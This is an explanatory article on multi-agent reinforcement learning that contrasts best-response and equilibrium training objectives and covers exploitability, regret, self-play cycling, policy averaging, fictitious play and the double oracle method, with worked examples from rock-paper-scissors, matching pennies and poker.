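# Training for equilibrium versus training to beat fixed opponents

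## Best response and equilibrium as training objectives

Game theory studies situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent improves by trial and error from a numerical reward. An agent learning to play a game against others can be trained toward either of two goals. It can learn a policy, or way of playing, that earns as much as possible against a particular opponent, or one that earns as much as possible against its worst-case opponent. The first is called a best response to that particular opponent. In two-player games with exactly opposed interests, the second is one half of a Nash equilibrium. The two policies can be very different, even in a game as simple as rock-paper-scissors.

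### Games, policies and learning

A game consists of players, the actions open to them in each situation, any chance events such as dice or dealt cards, and a payoff, the number each player receives for the outcome. A game is zero-sum if the payoffs always add up to zero, so with two players, one player's gain is the other's loss. In chess, both players see the whole position. Poker and rock-paper-scissors have hidden information (most authors write "imperfect information"), because poker players can't see each other's cards and rock-paper-scissors players choose at the same time. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) groups the positions a player cannot tell apart into a single information state. A policy, or strategy, is a rule that gives a probability for each action in each information state. A deterministic policy gives one action a probability of 1 in each information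 state. J(π, σ) is the expected payoff to a player who uses policy π against an opponent who uses policy σ.

In large games the policy is usually a neural network, often trained by policy-gradient learning. The agent plays a batch of games, and the training program compares the payoff that followed each action with the payoff expected in that situation. It then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to make actions that did better than expected more probable and the others less probable. Each update is therefore a small step towards a higher J(π, σ) against the opponent's current σ. Practical versions also limit the size of each update and reward the policy for keeping some randomness (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025, *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*). The opponent can be a fixed program or, in self-play, a current or past copy of the agent.

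### A fixed opponent as part of the environment

Single-agent reinforcement learning models the world as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities of moving between states and receiving rewards. In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Littman (1994) observed that this model can include other agents only as part of the environment, so their behaviour must be fixed.

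For an opponent whose policy really is fixed, this costs nothing. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives the construction. Suppose that in state s the agent takes action a while the opponent takes action b with probability σ(b | s), and that the two actions together lead to state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a, b). Averaging over the opponent's actions gives

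T_σ(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b σ(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b),

and the same averaging gives the expected reward. The opponent has become one more source of chance, like a loaded die. What remains is an ordinary Markov decision process, and its optimal policy is exactly a best response to σ. Any single-agent method will serve to look for it. The search also tends to be cheap by comparison: *NashDreamer* (2026), which presents an algorithm for hidden-information games, trained its best responses for 3,000 gradient steps, a tenth of the training behind the largest policy they were meant to beat.

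A best response to a fixed σ never needs to randomise. A policy that mixes several deterministic policies earns the weighted average of what they earn, which cannot exceed what the best of them earns. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (2022) notes that this remains true when players have private observations, although the deterministic policy may then have to depend on everything the agent has seen and done so far.

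An opponent may pick one of several policies at the start of a game and keep to it, without the agent seeing which. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) handles this by assuming perfect recall, which means the agent remembers all its past observations and actions, and by treating that history as the state. If the opponent's moves can depend arbitrarily on the game's history, a best response still exists but may be computationally infeasible to find. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) proves that a fast general method for finding one, even in a game with two states and two actions per player, would also solve learning parity with noise, which has no known fast algorithm.

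All of this depends on σ staying fixed. When the opponent is also learning, σ changes from game to game, and T_σ and the rewards change with it. The usual convergence proofs no longer apply because they assume that these quantities are constant, and the agent keeps learning to respond to a policy that the opponent no longer plays. Garrido-Merchán classes this as a failure of the modelling assumption, which careful implementation cannot fix. Self-play always has this problem because every improvement in the agent also changes its opponent, and in some games this causes training to cycle.

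### The two objectives

Best-response training takes an opponent policy σ as given and solves

max_π J(π, σ).

Here σ may be a single opponent or a known mixture of several. Determining σ is difficult. Rudolph and colleagues remark that finding out which opponents an agent will face may take too many resources or be impossible, and that a stable distribution of opponents may not exist.

Equilibrium training, in a two-player zero-sum game, solves

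max_π min_σ J(π, σ).

The expression takes the worst result each π can get against any σ, then selects the π for which that result is best. Littman defends this criterion by arguing that many games have no policy that is best against every opponent, so some rule is needed to determine which opponent counts. He acknowledges that the criterion prefers conservative policies that can force a draw to daring ones that win heavily against some opponents and lose heavily to others.

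Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper then scores, on average, 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.25 per game.

| Policy | Payoff against this opponent | Payoff against its worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | −1 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | −1 |
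| Always scissors | −0.25 | −1 |
| One third each | 0 | 0 |

Paper is the best response to an opponent who plays rock too often, but it loses 1 a game if that opponent notices and switches to scissors. The uniform mixture wins, draws and loses a third of its games each against any opponent, so it earns 0 on average, even against the one who overplays rock. The better choice depends on how sure the agent is about its opponent. If the opponent has switched to scissors with probability p, always playing paper earns 0.25(1 − p) − p on average, which is above zero only while p is below one fifth. *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on adapting to opponents in poker-like games, describes the same trade-off in general terms: equilibrium play is safe but earns less than it could against systematic errors, while a best response built on a wrong model of the opponent can be highly exploitable. Some methods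 compromise between the two.

### The minimax theorem

The worst-case objective amounts to announcing one's policy first and letting the opponent reply. If the opponent has to announce first instead, the agent can count on min_σ max_π J(π, σ), which is never smaller, because seeing the other side's policy cannot hurt. With deterministic policies only, the order decides everything in rock-paper-scissors: whoever announces first loses 1. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that randomisation removes the difference. In every finite two-player zero-sum game,

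max_π min_σ J(π, σ) = min_σ max_π J(π, σ) = v.

The number v is the minimax value, also called the value of the game. A policy that attains the left-hand side earns at least v on average against any opponent, as *Approximate exploitability* (2020) explains.

For a small game, linear programming finds both the value and the policy. Littman works through rock-paper-scissors. Write r, p and s for the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors, and ask for a guaranteed payoff of V against each of the opponent's three moves:

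p − s ≥ V (against rock), s − r ≥ V (against paper), r − p ≥ V (against scissors).

Adding the three lines gives 0 ≥ 3V, so no policy can guarantee more than 0. Setting V = 0 gives p ≥ s ≥ r ≥ p, so all three probabilities must be equal.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies (π\*, σ\*), each a best response to the other. In two-player zero-sum games, this is equivalent to both players solving the worst-case problem. Since σ\* is the most damaging reply to π\*, a player using π\* gets at least J(π\*, σ\*) against any opponent. That is also the most any player can get against σ\*, since π\* is the best reply to it. The two bounds are equal, so J(π\*, σ\*) must be v.

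By the same reasoning, equilibrium policies are interchangeable. Suppose a game has two equilibria, (π^A, σ^A) and (π^B, σ^B). The policy π^A earns at least v against every opponent, including σ^B, and σ^B concedes at most v to every opponent, including π^A. So π^A against σ^B yields exactly v, and neither side can improve on it alone, which makes this pair an equilibrium too. A player can therefore compute its own policy without knowing which equilibrium the other player's policy comes from. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) relies on this when it refers to a single player's "Nash strategy". The phrase does not make sense in general for games with more than two players or with interests that only partly conflict.

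Equilibrium policies often have to randomise, unlike best responses. Exceptions include backgammon and tic-tac-toe, where players take turns in full view of each other and a deterministic optimum always exists. In rock-paper-scissors, every policy earns 0 against an opponent who plays the uniform mixture, so every policy is a best response, including "always rock". An agent that trains against a perfect equilibrium player therefore has no incentive to learn the equilibrium policy itself.

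### Exploitability and regret

In large games training reaches an equilibrium only approximately, so researchers need a measure of how far away a pair of policies is. Let π₁ and π₂ be the policies in the two seats and J the payoff to player 1. Exploitability is

expl(π₁, π₂) = [max J(π₁′, π₂) − min J(π₁, π₂′)] / 2,

where the maximum runs over all policies π₁′ for player 1 and the minimum over all policies π₂′ for player 2. The maximum is what a best response takes from π₂. The minimum is what π₁ keeps against its worst enemy. Adding and subtracting v inside the bracket turns the formula into the average of two shortfalls, one for each player relative to the value of the game. Neither shortfall can be negative, so exploitability is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium, and because v cancels, nobody has to know it. Rudolph and colleagues read the figure as the expected winnings of a worst-case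 opponent who plays half of the games in each seat. The alternation matters in games where moving first is an advantage.

Some papers report the sum without dividing it by two and call it NashConv, so a pair of policies with an exploitability of 0.2 has a NashConv of 0.4.

When the same policy plays both seats, "always paper" has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible in this game. The rock-heavy opponent in the example has an exploitability of 0.25, and the uniform mixture has 0. The best response is therefore four times as exploitable as the opponent it was built to exploit.

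Schmid and colleagues call zero exploitability perfect defence, and add that an equilibrium policy can also win if the opponent makes mistakes. How much it wins depends on the game. In rock-paper-scissors, no move is a mistake against the uniform mixture, so the mixture only breaks even on average. In poker, many bad plays lose money even to an opponent who isn't trying to exploit them. Rudolph and colleagues report that in complex games even policies with low but positive exploitability tend to win reliably in practice, though this claim comes from experience and is not backed by a theorem.

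Regret measures something else: how well an agent did against the opponents it actually met. If the agent used policies π_1, …, π_T over T rounds while the opponent used σ_1, …, σ_T, its regret is

R_T = max_π Σ_t J(π, σ_t) − Σ_t J(π_t, σ_t),

the amount by which the best single fixed policy, chosen in hindsight, would have beaten the agent's own record. An agent that plays the uniform mixture for 100 rounds against the rock-heavy opponent expects to earn 0, while always playing paper would have earned 25, so its regret is 25 even though its exploitability is zero. The comparison holds the opponent's past play fixed, and a real opponent might well have reacted to all that paper. Regret nevertheless remains well defined when opponents change, and this makes it useful for analysing learners that train against each other. If both players in a zero-sum game keep their average regret close to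 zero, the averages of their policies approach an equilibrium.

### When the objectives give different agents

Littman ran an early comparison on a two-player toy version of soccer, played on a four-by-five grid. He trained two agents with Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action and picks the highest. He trained two more with minimax-Q, his variant, which replaces that maximum with the solution to a small matrix game that assumes a worst-case opponent. With each algorithm, one agent trained against a random player and the other against a second learner using the same algorithm. After a million steps, he froze all four agents and trained a new challenger against each as an approximate best response.

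| Learning rule | Training opponent | Wins against random player | Wins against hand-built player | Wins against own challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Random player | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0.0% |
| Q-learning | Another Q-learner | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0.0% |
| Minimax-Q | Random player | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q | Another minimax-Q learner | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |

The Q-learner trained on the random player beat it fastest, completing 11,300 games in 100,000 steps compared with 6,500 and 7,200 for the two minimax agents, but it never scored against its challenger. Littman attributes the other Q-learner's 76.3% to luck, since its defence happened to suit that particular hand-built player. The zero scores against challengers overstate the effect of the objective, though, because the experiment changes both the objective and the kind of policy available. Q-learning can produce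 only deterministic policies, and in this game every deterministic attack has a perfect defence. The minimax agents also fell short of the 50% that an equilibrium policy would secure, which Littman attributes to incomplete training.

In some games the choice of objective makes no difference to the solution. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, call a game transitive if each agent v has a rating f(v) and the result of v against w is the difference f(v) − f(w). The opponent's rating is then a constant in the maximisation, so the same policy is the best response to every opponent and is also the equilibrium policy. The choice of opponent can still affect how fast the agent learns. If the rating difference determines the probability of winning, as in the Elo system used in chess, an agent that already beats a weak opponent nearly every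 time gets almost no signal about how to improve. Self-play helps by supplying an opponent that improves along with the agent. Rock-paper-scissors has no such rating, because rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. In games with cycles like this, getting better against one opponent can mean getting worse against another.

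## Why self-play cycles in nontransitive games

Self-play relies on the assumption that an agent that beats its latest predecessor also beats all the earlier ones. This assumption fails in games like rock-paper-scissors, so each round of training can produce an agent that beats the previous one without making any overall progress.

### The self-play loop

Balduzzi and colleagues write the simplest form of self-play as a loop. Each iteration freezes a copy of the current agent v_t and trains the learner until it becomes an agent v_{t+1} that beats the copy. The next iteration does the same with v_{t+1}. The loop outputs the last agent.

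In a transitive game, the result φ(v, w) of v against w is the difference in ratings f(v) − f(w), so results add up:

φ(v₃, v₁) = φ(v₃, v₂) + φ(v₂, v₁),

since both sides equal f(v₃) − f(v₁). An agent that beats its parent therefore beats its grandparent by more.

In rock-paper-scissors, successive wins don't add up to overall improvement. If v₁ always plays rock, the best response v₂ always plays paper, v₃ always plays scissors, and v₄ always plays rock again. Each new agent wins every game against the one before it, yet all of them have the maximum exploitability of 1. A developer who logs only the score against the latest version sees only wins. The cycle shows up only in games against older versions or against a new opponent trained to exploit the current agent.

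A record of past games can be misleading when it doesn't include every strategy. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that someone who has seen only rock and paper will conclude that paper is the better agent. In the same way, an agent that looks dominated may belong to a cycle with members nobody has found yet.

### Transitive and cyclic parts

Most games are partly transitive and partly cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game between agents is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. They call a game cyclic if each agent's results average to zero over all agents, so an agent that beats some opponents must lose to others.

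One way to split results into transitive and cyclic parts is to use each agent's average result as its rating. The transitive part of each pairing is the difference between the two agents' ratings, and the rest is cyclic. Suppose φ is the probability of winning minus one half. A beats B in 80% of games, B beats C in 80%, and A and C each win half of their games against each other. Averaged over all three agents, with an agent's result against itself counted as zero, the ratings are 0.1 for A, 0 for B and −0.1 for C.

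| Pairing | Result φ | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B against C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| C against A | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

A and C score evenly because A's advantage in skill cancels C's advantage in the cyclic, rock-paper-scissors part of the game. Self-play that starts from C moves to B, then to A, and stops there because nothing beats A. If the cyclic part were any larger, C would beat A and self-play would cycle forever, even though A would still have the best average score. The split between skill and cyclic parts also depends on which agents are included in the average, so it reflects the population of agents as much as the rules of the game.

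For a purely cyclic example with infinitely many agents, Balduzzi and colleagues use what they call the disc game. Each agent is a point in a disc, v = (v₁, v₂), and the result is

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁.

Geometrically, this is the length of v times the length of w times the sine of the anticlockwise angle from v to w. An agent beats opponents less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to those less than half a turn clockwise. Three agents spaced evenly on a circle around the origin form a rock-paper-scissors cycle, and a larger circle makes the wins more decisive.

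The centre draws with every agent and is the only point that no agent can beat. In a disc of radius 1, an agent's exploitability equals its distance from the centre. Self-play by gradient steps moves each agent clockwise, at right angles to the line from the centre. With a step size of 0.1, the agent turns about 5.7 degrees around the centre per step, so each new agent beats its 31 most recent predecessors and loses to the 32nd. Each step also moves the agent slightly further from the centre, so until it reaches the rim, every new agent beats the last one but is more exploitable.

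### Gradient learning on the payoff xy

The same motion appears when two separate players learn against each other. Suppose one player chooses a number x to minimise the product xy, while the other chooses y to maximise it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0, where neither player can gain by changing only their own number.

This is equivalent to matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. One of them, the matching player, wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If the players show heads with probabilities ½ + x and ½ + y, the matching player's expected payoff is 4xy.

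Gradient learning moves x against the slope of xy and y along it. The slope is y in the x direction and x in the y direction. In continuous time, the limit of infinitely small steps, this gives

dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = x.

The squared distance from the equilibrium, x² + y², then changes at the rate 2x(−y) + 2y(x) = 0, so the pair circles the equilibrium at a constant distance forever. When y is positive, x falls until it is negative, which makes y fall. Once y is negative, x rises again, and the cycle continues.

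Actual training takes steps of finite size. If both players take a step of size η at the same time, the new values are x − ηy and y + ηx, and

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

With η = 0.1, the squared distance grows by a factor of 1.01 per step. After 100 steps it is 2.70 times as large, so the pair is 1.64 times as far from the equilibrium as at the start. A full turn takes about 63 steps and increases the distance by 37%. The pair spirals outward instead of circling because each step follows a straight tangent and lands slightly outside the circle.

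Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it. At η = 0.01, a full turn takes about 630 steps and increases the distance by 3%. Shrinking the steps over time doesn't bring the pair back, because every step still multiplies the squared distance by a number greater than 1. With steps of size 1/√t, a common schedule, the squared distance after T steps is T + 1 times its starting value. With steps of size 1/t, it levels off at about 3.7 times its starting value.

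If the players take turns, so that y responds to the new x, the quantity x² + y² − ηxy stays constant, so the pair (x, y) stays on a fixed ellipse. This removes the outward drift, but the pair still never converges.

In matching pennies, x and y are offsets to a probability, so they must stay between −½ and ½. A spiral that starts at a distance of 0.1 reaches 0.5 after about 324 steps of the xy calculation. From then on, one player or the other at times shows the same side almost every time.

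Self-play cycles in these games because the payoff is linear in each player's own strategy, so nothing pulls either player towards the mixed equilibrium. Zhong, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization*, note that simple gradient self-play converges when the payoff is strictly convex for the minimising player and strictly concave for the maximising one. The payoffs in matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors lack this curvature, and in the paper's experiments self-play against the latest agent orbits the equilibrium in both games. Some remedies add curvature by penalising movement away from a reference policy, while others average over the orbit.

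### Recurrence, drift and chaos

Theorists have proved that the circle and the spiral occur beyond the payoff xy, for a family of learning rules called follow the regularized leader. Each player scores every action by what it would have earned so far, then plays the mixture that maximises the total score minus a penalty on extreme mixtures. One choice of penalty gives multiplicative weights, in which an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score times a step size. Another gives a form of gradient learning.

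*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies these rules in continuous time. It proves that if a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium that uses every action, play from almost every starting point returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. This property, called Poincaré recurrence, rules out convergence except in trivial cases.

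The proof extends the two features of the circle. First, the payoff to each of a player's actions depends only on what the opponent does. As a result, a region of starting points in the space of score differences can stretch and bend but keeps its volume, so it cannot collapse to a point. Second, a quantity analogous to x² + y² stays constant and keeps the score differences bounded. Poincaré proved in 1890 that bounded motion that preserves volume keeps returning close to where it started, for almost every starting point.

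If no equilibrium uses every action, the players gradually abandon the actions that appear in no equilibrium and cycle among the rest. Play can settle completely only if the game has a single equilibrium and that equilibrium is deterministic. Even while play cycles, each player's average regret falls in proportion to 1/t, whatever the opponent does, so low regret doesn't show that the current policies are close to an equilibrium.

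The outward drift is also general in discrete time. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, show that when the equilibrium uses every action, the players move away from it and towards the boundary, where some action has a probability close to zero. They measure distance from the equilibrium by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which describes how far one probability distribution is from another. The result extends to players with different step sizes or penalties, and to some schedules of decreasing steps. Although some researchers had expected the discrete rule to behave like the continuous one, Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, proved the same outward movement for multiplicative weights with any constant step size, however small, unless play starts exactly at the equilibrium.

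These proofs assume that each player knows the exact expected payoff of every action, but a reinforcement learning agent has only the results of the games it has played. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) studies a version in which the players sample their actions, and finds that their strategies also end up near the boundary in every nontrivial two-player zero-sum game.

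Players can drift away from the equilibrium and still have total regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) proves this for gradient learning with a fixed step size in two-by-two games, and its proof uses the fact that they drift.

Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, showed that multiplicative weights also produces chaos. The volume of a small cloud of starting scores stays constant in continuous time, but under multiplicative weights it grows exponentially as long as no action's probability gets too close to zero. Two runs with almost identical starting scores can therefore end up far apart. They compare drift to changes in the weather, and chaos to the impossibility of forecasting the weather far ahead.

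The exponential growth can be very slow. For a three-by-three game, the theorem requires a step size of at most 1/2592. At that step size in rock-paper-scissors, the formula implies that the cloud takes about seven million steps to double in volume while play stays near the uniform mixture. The growth rate rises with the square of the step size. In practical training, the drift to the boundary is the more immediate problem, because an agent near the boundary is often highly exploitable.

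*GARIP* (Savcı, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, tested plain gradient self-play in two games. After 5,000 steps, the final policies had a NashConv, averaged over ten runs, of 1.999 in rock-paper-scissors and 1.998 in matching pennies. The maximum in both games is 2, which occurs when each player always repeats a single move.

### Hidden information and simultaneous moves

Balduzzi and colleagues observe that strategic cycles often arise in games with simultaneous moves or hidden information, such as rock-paper-scissors, poker and StarCraft. In these games, the value of an action depends on how often the opponent makes each of the choices that the player can't see.

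In a simplified poker hand, the pot holds 1 chip and one player bets 1 more, either with a hand that is sure to win or as a bluff with one that is sure to lose. The other player can fold or call by matching the bet. A call wins 2 chips against a bluff and loses 1 otherwise, so calling is profitable if more than a third of the bets are bluffs. A bluff wins 1 chip if the other player folds and loses 1 if not, so bluffing is profitable if the other player folds more than half the time.

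Self-play can cycle around these thresholds. The learner calls every bet against an agent that bluffs too much. Bluffing loses money against that learner, so the next agent stops bluffing. Every bet then means a strong hand, so the right reply is to fold, which makes bluffing profitable again. At equilibrium, a third of the bets are bluffs and the other player calls half of all bets. At these rates, calling earns the same as folding and bluffing earns the same as giving up, so a learner can drift away from the equilibrium without earning less and restart the cycle.

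Chess and Go have deterministic optimal policies, so a player doesn't need to mix moves in particular proportions. A learner can still fail to find such a policy. An agent trained against a deterministic opponent learns to play only the positions that this opponent allows, and may respond poorly to a different opponent.

Savcı's experiments with perfect-information board games gave mixed results. He trained agents by self-play for 1,000 updates, froze them, and trained a new opponent against each for 400 updates. The opponent's win rate only roughly measures how exploitable the agent was, because a stronger opponent might have won more often.

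| Game | Opponent's win rate against the agent |
|---|---|
| Connect Four | 79% |
| Othello | 94% |
| Animal Shogi (a small relative of chess, on a 3 × 4 board) | 25% |

In Animal Shogi, the opponent's win rate fell steadily, from 52% after 250 self-play updates to 28% after 1,000. In Connect Four and Othello, it barely fell. Savcı reads this as a sign that self-play cycles in those two games and converges in Animal Shogi. However, a flat win rate is weak evidence of cycling, since an agent that learns too slowly would also produce one. Savcı himself attributes an equally flat result in Hex, after 10,000 updates, to the limits of the learner.

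### The spinning-top hypothesis

Self-play succeeds in games like Go even though cycles are common. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) suggest that this is because the cycles are mostly among policies of middling strength. They picture a game's policies arranged by strength along the axis of a spinning top, whose width at each height represents the amount of cycling among policies of that strength. The top is narrow at both ends because there are few ways to play perfectly or to lose as reliably as possible, and wide in between because there are many ways to be mediocre.

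In its idealised form, the hypothesis sorts policies into layers. Every policy in a higher layer beats every policy in a lower one, so cycles occur only within a layer. Going up, the layers get larger and then smaller again. An agent that trains against just its latest version can cycle within a large layer. If it trains against a set of opponents large enough to cover the layer, any policy that beats them all must come from a higher layer. The number of opponents it needs should therefore fall as it gets stronger.

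Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that long games contain enormous cycles. Suppose the players can exchange n bits through their moves while either can still win. Then there are 2ⁿ deterministic policies that can identify each other from their early moves and consult a prearranged table to decide which of them deliberately loses. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a single cycle through all the policies. They estimate that such a cycle in Go would have a length of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Cycles can therefore occur even when both players see the full state of the game, although policies that lose on purpose are not strong.

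They looked for the shape in policies collected from actual games, including tic-tac-toe, small versions of Go and Quoridor, and StarCraft II. For the larger games they could use only samples of policies, many of them from search programs set to different depths. To sort the policies into clusters, they found an equilibrium of the table of results, removed the policies it used as the top cluster, and repeated this with the rest. In most of the games, the clusters were small at the top and bottom and large in the middle. Rock-paper-scissors and three-card Kuhn poker did not fit the pattern. In a separate experiment, populations of learning agents stopped cycling once they were large enough.

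The evidence for the hypothesis is suggestive at best. One NeurIPS reviewer of *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* objected that a table filled with random winners might produce the same bulge, since most policies would beat about half the others. The reviewer asked for tests on random games and still wanted them after reading the reply. Another reviewer found the fit tight for Quoridor but poor for the StarCraft data. A third pointed out that the spinning top's lower tip depends on including agents designed to lose, which nobody would normally build.

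The theorem about long cycles doesn't settle the question either, because it doesn't describe how cycles are distributed across levels of strength. As the first reviewer noted, it would apply equally to a long game with random outcomes.

If the hypothesis holds, agents that start from human games or use search begin higher on the spinning top, where it is narrower, and should need fewer opponents to make progress. A reviewer noted that the paper had not tested this idea.

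## Averaging past policies to reach equilibrium

When two players' policies circle an equilibrium, the average of each player's policies can come close to it even if no single policy does. In two-player zero-sum games, how close the averages come depends only on the players' regret, and the proof takes a few lines.

### From regret to equilibrium

Suppose two players have used the policies π_1, …, π_T and σ_1, …, σ_T over T rounds, and J is the payoff to player 1. Their regrets are

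R₁ = max_π Σ_t J(π, σ_t) − Σ_t J(π_t, σ_t),

R₂ = Σ_t J(π_t, σ_t) − min_σ Σ_t J(π_t, σ).

What player 1 earned is what player 2 lost, so these payoffs cancel when the two lines are added:

R₁ + R₂ = max_π Σ_t J(π, σ_t) − min_σ Σ_t J(π_t, σ).

Let π̄ and σ̄ be the average policies, which play each of the T past policies with probability 1/T. Any policy π earns J(π, σ̄) = (1/T) Σ_t J(π, σ_t) against σ̄, and the same holds for player 2 against π̄. Therefore

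R₁ + R₂ = T [max_π J(π, σ̄) − min_σ J(π̄, σ)] = 2T · expl(π̄, σ̄),

and the exploitability of the average policies is (R₁ + R₂) / (2T).

Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, credit the two-player result to Freund and Schapire (1999). The cancellation works only when the players' interests are exactly opposed. In other games, low regret generally leads only to a weaker kind of equilibrium.

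Some learning rules keep regret to the order of √T against any opponent, so the exploitability of the average policy falls at least as fast as 1/√T. At that rate, cutting exploitability to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds. Cai and colleagues also describe a variant of multiplicative weights that counts the most recent payoffs twice. If both players use it, the exploitability of the average policy falls in proportion to 1/T.

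### A multiplicative-weights run

Suppose two players play matching pennies, both using multiplicative weights with a step size of 0.5. The matching player starts by showing heads 80% of the time, and the other player 50%. In this game, exploitability is the sum of the distances between each player's probability of heads and one half.

| Round | Heads in this round (matching player, other player) | Exploitability | Average share of heads so far | Exploitability of the average |
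|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0%, 50.0% | 0.30 | 80.0%, 50.0% | 0.30 |
| 10 | 6.6%, 70.3% | 0.64 | 41.3%, 31.9% | 0.27 |
| 30 | 1.3%, 5.5% | 0.93 | 53.1%, 39.0% | 0.14 |
| 100 | 100.0%, 6.6% | 0.93 | 51.8%, 54.6% | 0.06 |

The current policies swing closer and closer to the extremes, while their averages settle near one half. Each long run of heads is followed by a long run of tails, and although the runs get longer, each one makes up a smaller share of the whole history. After 100 rounds the two regrets add up to 12.8, and dividing by 200 gives the 0.06 in the table. The exploitability of the average doesn't fall steadily, and is 0.11 after both 20 and 40 rounds.

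The guarantee covers only the average of the policies, so a developer has to deploy that average. Deploying the policies from round 100 instead would give almost none of this benefit.

### Averaging in sequential games

The proof treats the average as a mixture of whole policies. As Rudolph and colleagues describe it, a player in a game with several decisions draws one past policy at random before the game starts and follows it to the end. Averaging the action probabilities separately at each decision generally gives a different policy.

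Suppose a poker game has two rounds of betting. Policy A always bets in both rounds. Policy B never bets in the first round, so it never uses its rule for the second round after a first-round bet, which is to give up. A half-and-half mixture of the two policies bets twice in half of its games and never gives up after a bet. Averaging their probabilities at each decision instead gives a policy that bets in the first round in half of its games and then gives up in half of those. A quarter of its games therefore follow a line of play that neither A nor B produces, and an opponent can profit from it.

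The remedy is to weight each policy by how often it reaches the decision. Let w_t(s) be the probability that the player's own choices under π_t lead to information state s, leaving out chance and the opponent's choices. The single policy that plays exactly like the mixture is

π̄(a | s) = Σ_t w_t(s) π_t(a | s) / Σ_t w_t(s).

After a first-round bet, A has weight 1 and B has weight 0, so the average policy always bets again. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, Heinrich and Silver (2016) build their method on this equivalence. *Automated Construction of Bounded-Loss Imperfect-Recall Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games* (2018) notes that fictitious play needs the equivalence to keep its convergence guarantee in sequential games.

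### Averaging neural networks

Applying the formula directly requires visiting every information state, and *Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games* (2024) points out that this takes too much computation in large games. One alternative is to store every past network and draw one at the start of each game. Another is to train a separate network to imitate the mixture. Heinrich and Silver do this in neural fictitious self-play, where one network learns a best response and a second learns to copy the first one's past choices. The second network's training examples come from games actually played, so each past policy contributes only in situations it reaches. Sampling therefore accounts for the weights w_t(s), although the second network adds its own errors.

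Averaging the networks' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, doesn't average their policies, because a network's output isn't a linear function of its weights. For example, suppose a network has a single weight, which sets the logarithm of the odds of showing heads. One copy shows heads 99% of the time and another 50%. Averaging their policies gives heads 74.5% of the time, but a network with their average weight shows heads 91% of the time.

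With larger networks, averaging the weights of two networks that play the same policy can also produce a different policy. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, doesn't change a network's policy. But averaging the original weights with the swapped ones makes the two units identical, which usually does change it. Weight averaging may still work well in practice, but the regret theorem doesn't cover it.

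### Fictitious play

Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, modifies the self-play loop by training each player to best respond to the average of the opponent's past policies instead of the latest one. That same year, Julia Robinson proved that the averages converge to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both players start with rock and switch moves whenever two best responses are tied. The first twelve moves are then one rock, two papers, three scissors, three rocks and three papers. Each of these policies is maximally exploitable, as in ordinary self-play, but the average after T rounds has an exploitability of exactly 1/T. If the players instead stay with their current move at ties, the runs keep getting longer and the exploitability of the average falls only in proportion to 1/√T.

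Within each iteration the opponent is a fixed mixture, so finding the best response is an ordinary single-agent problem. The search for equilibrium happens in the outer loop, which updates the mixture after each best response is found. Reinforcement learning finds only approximate best responses, but *A Generalized Extensive-Form Fictitious Play Algorithm* (2023) restates a theorem by Leslie and Collins under which these are acceptable in theory, provided that their errors shrink to zero as the iterations continue.

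This approach takes a lot of computation. Rudolph and colleagues stress that each iteration requires solving an entire reinforcement learning problem, and *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes that the number of iterations can grow exponentially. Fictitious play also keeps every early policy in the average at full weight, however weak it was, so much of the training goes into beating opponents that are already easy to beat.

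### Double oracle and PSRO

The double oracle algorithm, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, chooses the weights more selectively. It keeps a list of policies for each player and repeats four steps:

1. Fill in a table with the expected payoff of every listed policy against every policy on the opponent's list.
2. Treat the table as a small game, in which a move is the choice of a policy, and compute its equilibrium.
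3. Find each player's best response to the opponent's equilibrium mixture, searching all policies in the full game.
4. Add these responses to the lists, or stop if neither of them gains anything.

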